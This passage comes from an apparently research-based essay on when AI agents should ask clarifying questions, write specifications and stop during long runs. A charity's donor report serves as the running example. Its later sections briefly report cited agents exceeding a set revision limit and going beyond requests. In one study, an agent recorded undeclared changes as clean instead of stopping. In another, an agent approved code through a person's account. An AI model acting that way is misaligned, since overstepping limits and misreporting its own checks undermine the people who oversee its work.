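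Gulati and colleagues conclude that no current model asks at the best time. For questions about the goal, they put that time in the first 10% of the run, based mainly on MCP-Atlas. But the sessions in which they observed when models ask were on TheAgentCompany, where an early answer about the goal did not help. The models asked later than seems sensible, but the study doesn't show that this hurt their results. GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

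Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and nobody seems to have repeated the timing experiment on the newer ones. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about whether newer models ask good questions. Simulated users with different backgrounds gave web tasks to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 3,330 runs, the agents asked 609 questions, and only 24% of those concerned something the user had left out.

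Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before doing anything. Completion of the users' tasks went from 0.434 to 0.421, so the early question did not help. This is partly because the scoring followed the original task even when a simulated user answered with a new condition. The result is still a useful check on the timing curves from Gulati and colleagues' experiment, in which the agent always received exactly the information it lacked. An agent that has to work out for itself what is missing will often ask about something else.

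The type of information missing also affects whether an agent asks at all. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and other recent models on tasks with incomplete instructions. They estimated that if every agent that asked a question then did as well as with full instructions, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents completed 78% of the tasks with missing constraints but broke the unstated rules each time, since a missing rule does not stop them from finishing. The estimate does not account for commitment, so it corresponds to V(0) rather than to the value of a late answer.

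How often agents asked questions depended more on the *harness*, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, than on the model. Agents asked in 27% of runs on incomplete tasks with one harness, and in 9% to 11% with the other three.

### Waiting for a better answer

In LHAW, a language model created every gap by deleting information from the original instructions, such as the CSV format or the shade of blue. This report calls these gaps unstated requirements. The answer to each exists before the run begins and is equally correct 10% and 90% of the way through, so delay can only reduce its value.

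If the director hasn't yet formed a preference, asking later also has a benefit, because she is more likely to stand by an answer she gives after reading a page. The expected gain from asking is roughly the chance of getting an answer she would still endorse at the end, multiplied by the gain from such an answer.

For the gain, we can borrow the figures for goals on MCP-Atlas, where an answer added 0.38 at 10% of the run and 0.10 at 30%. The chances have to be invented, because no study has measured them. Suppose that an answer is sound with probability 0.2 at 10%, when the director has seen nothing, and 0.9 at 30%, when she has seen some of the report:

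- Asking at 10%: 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076
- Asking at 30%: 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09

Waiting does slightly better here, but only because the early answer is very unreliable. If the early answer were sound a quarter of the time, asking at 10% would gain 0.095, more than waiting does. If it were sound at least 27% of the time, asking at 10% would beat even a perfectly reliable answer at 30%. When work is as hard to rescue as it was on MCP-Atlas, an agent should usually ask early, despite the risk that the person will change their mind.

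The conclusion reverses for goals on SWE-Bench Pro, where an answer added 0.40 at 10% and 0.35 at 30%. With the same invented chances, asking early gains 0.08 and waiting gains 0.315, nearly four times as much. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly when the agent can revise its work easily. An agent can rewrite ten pages in a gentler tone fairly easily, so tone may be closer to the SWE-Bench Pro case than to the first one.

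The sum also treats an unsound answer as equivalent to not asking. Such an answer may well be worse, because the agent will follow it. If each unsound answer lowered the chance of success by 0.05, the first comparison would become 0.036 for asking early and 0.085 for waiting.

An early draft can avoid most of the dilemma. The agent writes one page at the start and asks the director to react to it, rather than asking about tone in the abstract. If this raises the chance of a sound answer at the 10% mark from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.38, or 0.266, about three times that of either plan. Even if writing the page delayed the answer and reduced its potential gain from 0.38 to 0.25, the expected gain would still be 0.175. Without a delay, the draft beats waiting if it raises the chance of a sound answer above 0.24, so it doesn't have to be very good at bringing out her preference.

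A draft helps only with questions that a small sample can reveal, such as the one about tone. The agent can't ask about a conflict between two ledgers until someone finds it, so it should open both before writing anything that depends on them.

### What it costs to interrupt someone

Every plan that involves asking the director takes up her time, and the interruption can also add to her stress. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer a personnel manager's email. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, people finished in about 20 minutes when interrupted, compared with 23 when left alone, and made no more errors. But they wrote slightly less, and their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Their ratings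 of frustration, time pressure and effort also rose.

It made little difference whether the supervisor's questions concerned the work at hand, so an agent can't assume that a question is harmless just because it is relevant.

Routine email is easy to resume after an interruption, but more demanding work may not be. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A question that takes ten seconds to answer could therefore delay such work by up to an hour.

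Small differences in how much a question disturbs the director can decide a close case. Suppose that asking her just after she has sent her request, while she is still thinking about it, is as bad as lowering the chance of success by 0.01. Asking later, when she is busy with something else, is as bad as lowering it by 0.03. The early question in the first comparison is then worth 0.066 and the later one 0.06, so waiting is no longer better. Reading a sample page takes longer than answering a question, but the draft would still be worth 0.216 after subtracting 0.05 for her time.

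Agents can also ask fewer questions and keep most of the benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, but only 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive. With the smaller number of questions, it kept about two thirds of the improvement in its partial-progress score.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead set firm limits on the number of questions. Eight models handled customer-service and shopping requests from simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions per session. Each question counted as one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the model could have avoided it. Limits of one to three questions reduced this burden by 36% to 73%,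 while the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score. That score includes what they would have achieved without asking anything, so the questions they gave up may have mattered more than the percentages suggest.

In the same study, a version that checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13%, with little effect on the score. Without such a check, an agent might waste the director's attention by asking her about fiscal years twice.

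The number of questions can be a misleading target, though. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search old records for it or ask a manager who is only sometimes free. They count interrupting the manager, the manager's time in answering, and delay as separate penalties. In one of their examples, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a single search will show whether they do. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails. If it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, it should ask immediately and do that work while the manager replies, even though it then needs the manager's help in 75% of cases instead of 50%.

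Wang and colleagues also let the agent keep searching while the manager is busy, and let it withdraw its question if it finds the answer. They assume that every answer is correct, so their model suits questions about fiscal years better than questions about tone.

How much work an agent must redo after a late answer depends on the order of its steps as well as on how long it waits. The agents in the timing experiment did not know that an answer was coming, so they had no reason to postpone the steps that depended on it. An agent that has just asked a question can do the other steps first. After sending the director a sample page, for example, it can reconcile the ledgers, check the totals and build the charts, none of which depends on whether she wants the report to be frank or gentle. If she replies the next morning, half the run may be over, but the agent will have at most one page of prose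 to rewrite.

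## What a specification written in advance can still do

While the agent waits for an answer about tone, it can reconcile the ledgers, but only if it has identified tone as the undecided part. The director can help by deciding some things before the run begins, and many engineers would advise her to decide as many as possible.

Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, gives the standard reasons for writing a specification in advance. He was trying to explain why large programs were much more dependable than computer scientists had predicted. He concluded that extra effort is most worthwhile at the very start of a project, when engineers study what the customer needs and where the product will be used. By his account, most projects that were cancelled or failed on delivery had already begun to go wrong at that stage. When engineers then turn the requirements into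 a specification, he wrote, finding a single error "would fully repay all the effort expended".

Hoare knew that customers change their minds, but he did not think this justified starting to program sooner. He wanted managers to "capture the true requirements" and set deadlines for changes. This assumes that true requirements exist, which is true of the director's fiscal years but may not be true of her view of tone. He gave no figures for the benefit, and he also credited much of software's reliability to testing and to fixing errors in products already in use.

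A specification written in advance also helps more when the work is hard to redo. In 1996, rewriting a program took programmers weeks or months. Weber and colleagues describe a developer who took only a few minutes to fix a report built to the wrong specification. Hoare's argument is weaker for work that an agent can quickly rebuild, but just as strong for an email to 3,000 donors, which can't be unsent.

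### Specification-first tools

Several companies now sell or give away tools that make coding agents work from a written specification. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced one called Spec Kit, which has four phases:

1. The developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification.
2. The developer adds technical constraints, and the agent writes a plan.
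3. The agent divides the plan into small tasks that it can test separately.
4. The agent carries out the tasks, and the developer reviews each change.

The developer checks the result of each phase before the next one starts. An optional command, described in Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*, has the agent look for gaps in the specification, ask about them and add the answers. Amazon's Kiro works similarly. According to its *Specs*, it produces separate files for requirements, design and tasks, but developers can skip the approvals for features they already understand well.

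GitHub argues that a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves an agent to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. It tells developers to start with a specification, update it as they learn more about their users, and then have the agent regenerate the plan.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use these tools, drawing on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, as well as Reddit discussions and 266 public projects. Most practitioners wrote specifications for large new features and skipped them for small jobs. Some realized what they had not yet decided when they read the agent's draft. Even so, their intentions kept developing as they built, and some with only a vague idea made a prototype first. Most thought that specifications made agents more reliable,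 but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models.

Agents wrote most of these specifications, and most users read only parts of them. A line that the agent wrote and nobody read is closer to an assumption the agent reported where nobody looked than to an instruction from the person. A forty-page document can therefore seem to leave nothing open while containing dozens of the agent's guesses.

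### Questions that recover deleted details

Experiments support the advice to ask before building. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 real reports of software problems, which removed much of the detail. Agents then tried to fix the problems with the full report, with the short one, or with the short one and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

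When the instructions required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Without that instruction, the agents mostly didn't ask.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave similar tasks to a system that separates looking for missing information from writing the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system fixed 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. This brought it closer to agents that had full instructions. However, *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the system often fails to ask necessary questions.

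Both experiments start from complete reports with details removed. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user answers only from the original report and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information. The results are therefore evidence only about unstated requirements, as with LHAW's tasks. Agents in *Ambig-SWE* could ask at any point in a run, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of asking before starting work from the benefit of asking at all. The timing results on missing goals are better evidence about the benefit of asking first.

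### The same requirements, all at once or in stages

A more recent experiment seems to favour the opposite approach. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, by Feng, Wu and colleagues, introduces FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks in 34 existing projects. Each task has two to eight stages, each of which adds requirements to the same software. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to adjust when someone drags a shape.

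Twelve models attempted every task in three ways:

| How the requirements arrived | Chances the agent had to respond | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | One session | 40.3% |
| In stages | One per stage | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | Up to three per stage | 64.1% |

All 12 models did better with stages than with everything at once, and better still with corrections. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, went from 59.0% with everything at once to 68.9% with stages and 72.1% with corrections.

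The experiment doesn't show that people should stop writing specifications in advance, because agents that received the requirements in stages also got more attempts. In a two-stage task, an agent given the full specification had one session, an agent given the requirements in stages had up to two responses, and an agent given both stages and corrections had up to six. Each new message also directed the agent's attention to one part of the task, whereas an agent with the full specification had to divide up the work itself.

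Feng and colleagues wrote all the requirements before any agent started, then revealed them in a fixed order. Nobody discovered or reconsidered a requirement during the experiment. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering the same complete specification, and its results are compatible with writing everything down first and handing it over piece by piece. To test late specification itself, researchers would need to give some agents the full specification and then as many further sessions as the other agents had, each devoted to checking one part. Feng and colleagues did not include that condition, although they note that their three conditions gave agents different opportunities to focus and to revisit failures.

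Working in stages can also break earlier work. When agents worked in stages with corrections, 11.4% of the requirements they had already met failed a later check. When a stage failed its checks at first, agents fixed everything within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

The first row of the table also shows a limit on what any specification can achieve. Those agents had nothing left to ask about, and they still failed about 60% of the tasks. Writing a longer specification would not fix such failures.

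### What the later requirements were

Feng and colleagues also asked how much of each later request an agent could have anticipated. They divided the requests into 147 groups of related requirements and labelled each group by comparing it with what the agent already knew:

| Relation to the earlier conversation | Groups |
|---|---|
| Followed a direction that earlier requests supported | 42 |
| Took a new direction or needed information that was unavailable earlier | 85 |
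| Neither | 20 |

Only 16 of the 42 were clear enough in their details, and safe enough to guess, for an agent to build them without waiting for the request. Most of the others were clear in direction but not in exact behaviour.

According to the full list of labels, the earlier requests had weakly suggested all of the remaining 20, and none depended on new information from the user. Someone using the software could have discovered one in a basic trial, 11 in realistic use, and eight in unusual cases or over longer use. These are the nearest thing in FeatureLoop to unforeseen choices. An agent could find many of them by trying out its own work as a customer would, and could propose changes before anyone complained.

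The figure of 85 doesn't measure how many requirements were impossible to state at the outset. "New information" here means that the agent could not have got it from the conversation so far, but the user may have known it all along. For example, one task asks for a check on web-server modules and a tool that formats lengths of time. These are almost unrelated, so an agent could not infer one from the other, but a user who wanted both could have mentioned them in the same message.

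The proportions also come from tasks that researchers built from public requests and then extended. Coding agents assigned the first labels and one of the researchers reviewed them all, but confidence was high for only 65 of the 147.

### Doing the work twice

A person who can't list every requirement in advance can do the task once to find out what they are. In *Specifying and Prototyping*, Berry and Wing (1984) made this idea central to their argument about two methods that often compete. In one, engineers write a formal specification, in a language precise enough for a computer to check, and then write the program. In the other, they build a first version, let users test it, and then build the real one.

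Berry and Wing suspected that both methods had produced good software for the same reason. With either method, the delivered program was the engineers' second pass through the whole problem, and they had already found most of the "tricky corners" on the first.

The first pass has to make difficulties hard to skip. In a loose description, people can skip over one without noticing, which Berry and Wing call "cheating". A computer checking a formal specification will reject a contradiction, and a working version with an unresolved difficulty will crash or annoy its users.

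Berry and Wing offered this as a conjecture. They had considered only successful projects, and they accepted that a second pass is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. They cited an experiment in which groups of students built the same product by different methods. The groups that prototyped wrote smaller programs that performed about as well and took less effort, but they planned less and had more trouble fitting the parts together. The experiment did not settle whether the conjecture holds, because its specifications were not necessarily formal and its prototypers never went on to a second version.

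If Berry and Wing are right, much of a specification's value comes from the act of writing it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is also true with today's tools, and suggest a test with three conditions: the developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent, writes one and withholds it, or writes none. If developers who withhold their specifications do nearly as well as those who share them, writing the specification helped more than giving it to the agent.

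Current specifications also lack the protection against cheating that Berry and Wing wanted. Spec Kit and Kiro produce ordinary prose, which a computer cannot check as strictly as a formal language. A second agent can review it, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent may find code consistent with an ambiguous requirement because the requirement allows several versions.

The two methods probably also find different gaps. Checking a formal specification exposes contradictions and forgotten cases but gives the customer little to react to. A prototype can reveal an unformed preference because people can try it. Neither will reveal a conflict in the charity's ledgers unless somebody uses the real accounts, so a mock-up of the report with invented figures would not show it.

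An agent can reduce the effort that a first pass takes. AlphaEvolve's users did this on a small scale with quick local tests. The charity's agent could write the entire report overnight, in a folder that nobody else uses, to find out what questions come up. In the morning the director would answer them, and the agent would write the report again. Both would have to treat the first version as disposable. That is difficult when it looks finished, and if the director skims and approves it, she has accepted every assumption in it.

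### Would a better model know the answer?

Whether this problem could plausibly be temporary depends on the kind of gap. Some people will think it is temporary because a sufficiently capable agent would know the director well enough to predict her answers, making both questions and specifications unnecessary.

Prediction should work well for unstated requirements and keep improving. The director already wants fiscal years, and the audited accounts and last year's report contain evidence of this. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its own knowledge. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* is a benchmark for coding assistants that use a person's earlier sessions to settle ambiguities. The evidence from earlier work may be out of date. A commenter on the paper's web page asks for a way to forget old preferences, so that an assistant doesn't apply last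 month's to this week's problems.

If the FeatureLoop labels are right, the conversation supported a precise, low-risk guess for only 11% of the later requirements. A stronger model given the same conversation would not do much better, because the conversation doesn't contain the information needed. Access to the user's emails or past projects might help far more.

For an unforeseen choice, the agent would have to predict both a fact and a preference. Even detailed knowledge of the director would not reveal that the ledgers conflict, so the agent has to open them. A faster agent can do this before it asks its first question, so that the director can settle the choice at the outset. Once the agent knows about the conflict, it may well be able to predict that she wants the figure the auditors would accept.

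If the director hasn't yet formed a preference, it isn't obvious what the agent should predict. It could correctly predict what she would say if asked now, but she would withdraw that answer after reading a draft. It could instead predict what she will want after reading a draft, but that may depend on which draft she reads.

Suppose a perfect model of the director predicts, to use invented numbers, a 70% chance that she will end up wanting a frank report if she reads a frank page first, and a 40% chance if she reads a gentle page first. Even accurate predictions don't determine which page the agent should show her. If it shows her the gentle page and she then prefers a gentle report, the agent has helped produce the predicted preference.

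Prediction makes more sense if reading order doesn't affect the final preference. If the director would end up preferring the gentle report whichever page she read first, a good enough model could predict that and write the gentle version immediately. Such cases should be common, at least among people with enough practice, if Plott is right that people discover preferences they already have, and less common if people construct their preferences. Nobody has measured this for delegated work, but researchers could record an agent's predictions, randomly assign people different drafts, and check whether their final views matched the predictions regardless of the draft.

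Even a correct prediction doesn't give the agent permission to act on it. Being 99% sure that the director will approve the report doesn't entitle the agent to send it to donors. She may also need to read the draft because she will have to defend its tone herself when the largest donor calls about the bad year, and the agent's prediction that she would like it would be a weak defence.

### What to settle before the run

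The director can settle several things without having seen a draft or opened a ledger:

| What to settle | Example for the donor report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Donors should understand where the money went and what the charity has changed since the bad year |
| Limits | Use only the accounts folder, and do not name anyone the charity has helped |
| Irreversible actions | Do not email anyone or alter the ledgers |
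| Who decides what | The agent chooses the charts, the director decides on tone and on conflicting figures, and the finance officer makes any corrections to the accounts |

The purpose is worth writing down even if it seems obvious, because it can guide the agent on questions that nobody foresaw. If the agent finds that most of the overspending went on one emergency appeal, the purpose in the table gives it a reason to explain the appeal, which an instruction such as "include a table for each year" would not. A sentence about what students would do with the grading report might have saved Weber and colleagues' developer from specifying checkboxes.

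Some direct evidence supports stating limits. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never went beyond the request when it ended with a statement of what the agent could and could not do. Without that statement, the agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues warn that the agent may have just followed the text without working out where the boundary lay. If so, it may not respect a limit that the director forgets to mention.

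*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in operating live software, all based on real incidents. When it was unclear which system a request referred to, agents often acted on the wrong one, and clues about how far the damage could spread had little effect on them. This gives the director a reason to be especially careful about irreversible actions, and not to count on an agent to slow down because an action is dangerous.

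The director also shouldn't rely on instructions alone. Abdo and Brom describe another study of AI agents in which one agent and its reviewer went through 67 rounds of revision, although the instructions set a limit of 30. Limits that the software enforced did hold. The director can set this kind of limit by giving the agent read-only access to the ledgers and no access to the mailing list, so that she doesn't have to predict how it might misunderstand her.

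The director can also reserve decisions about tone for herself before she has any view on it. This is a form of planned renegotiation in which the parties agree beforehand who will settle each point.

### What to do about everything else

For the remaining points, the agent should make choices that are easy to reverse. It can keep the figures separate from the prose, generate every table from the original data, and make the calendar a setting that can be changed in one place. If the director later prefers calendar years, the agent can rebuild the tables without rewriting the report.

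Sometimes the agent can prepare both versions. This is manageable only if the alternatives stay small. Three independent two-way choices produce eight possible reports, but if each choice affects a single paragraph, the agent has to write only six paragraphs, and the director can choose one from each pair.

The agent should also list its assumptions. Each entry should give the choice the agent made, the main alternative, and what would have to change if the director disagreed. For example, an entry might read, "I used the finance office's ledger for the bad year. The grants database gives a figure £40,000 higher. Switching would change two tables and the opening paragraph." The most important entries should come first, because she may not read to the end.

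But an agent can't list an assumption it didn't notice making, so it helps to have a second agent compare the report with the director's instructions and list every point the instructions don't settle. Abdo and Brom's workflow includes a similar reviewer, which checks plans and specifications against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found problems serious enough to block the document in 15 of 20 cases. Nobody checked how many defects it missed.

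Finally, the director and the agent should agree on when the agent will stop. Some stops can be scheduled, such as after the first page and before anything is sent outside the organisation. Others can depend on what the agent finds, such as "stop if two sources differ by more than £1,000" or "stop if you would have to leave out a programme". Rules like these cover choices that nobody could have described in advance.

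Abdo and Brom's results show how such rules can fail. They used their workflow for nine projects, including software, books and the paper itself, and a person approved each stage. After every block of tasks, the agent in charge compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped after only four of those 11. In other cases it recorded undeclared changes as clean or added them to the inventory. The agent was checking its own work, and for the most part only its instructions required it to stop.

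Although Abdo and Brom had designed a strict specification-first process, most of the 11 cases came from requests they made partway through or from the software environment. The process had no rule for changing the task list during a round of work, so the agents improvised numbered amendments, which Abdo and Brom approved. It would be simpler to expect amendments from the start and record what changed, who asked for it, and which finished work it affects.

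A stop is also useless if nobody pays attention to it. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its code. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

### Long runs with nobody watching

Suppose the agent works on the report for eight hours overnight, with a 30% chance of making a wrong assumption that spoils everything it does afterwards. If the mistake is equally likely at any time, it spoils an average of four hours of work when it happens, or 1.2 hours averaged over all runs. Stopping halfway for the director to check the work would cut that to 0.6 hours if she spotted every mistake. But if the agent stops at 2 a.m. and she replies at 8 a.m., the report will be six hours late to save an average of 36 minutes of the agent's work.

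An early stop is much more worthwhile. Wrong assumptions about the goal tend to come at the beginning, so suppose half of the 30% occur in the first half-hour. If the agent shows the director a sample page and a list of assumptions at the half-hour mark, before she goes home, she can prevent 7.5 hours of spoiled work in 15% of runs. That saves more than an hour per run on average and causes no overnight delay.

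Before a long unattended run, the agent should work for half an hour with someone available to answer questions. In that time it should open all the sources, look for conflicts, write a page from the most difficult year and ask its questions. If another choice comes up overnight, it should pick the option that is easiest to reverse, record it, and carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. It should stop completely only if all the remaining work depends on the choice or the next step is irreversible. In the morning, the agent should give the director the list of open choices before the report.

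Some tasks are unsuitable for long unattended runs. An agent can draft a report overnight because everything it does can wait for approval. If it were negotiating with a supplier, each message would commit the charity a little further, and the messages could not be retracted even if the agent listed its assumptions.

### What staged specification costs

Planning and checking take time and money. One team in Agarwal and colleagues' Reddit data found that specification-first runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that the code was better. In FeatureLoop, corrections increased average token use per run by 47.2%. For a report that costs a few pounds to generate, the extra cost hardly matters. The director's time is usually worth more, and each stop uses some of it.

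Written specifications also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a document that says a user's session expires after 30 minutes, when somebody has since decided on 60. Agents may still follow the old document. In an experiment that Abdo and Brom cite, 90.1% of agents' choices followed an outdated instruction file instead of the current code, unless the agents were told to correct it. If the director once told the agent to use a formal tone, that instruction could still affect her reports three years later. She should date standing instructions, and the agent should mention any old ones it is relying on.

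None of this is worth doing for a small task. If the director wants a two-line reply to a donor, the agent should draft one and leave it unsent, because she can read a draft faster than she can answer a question.
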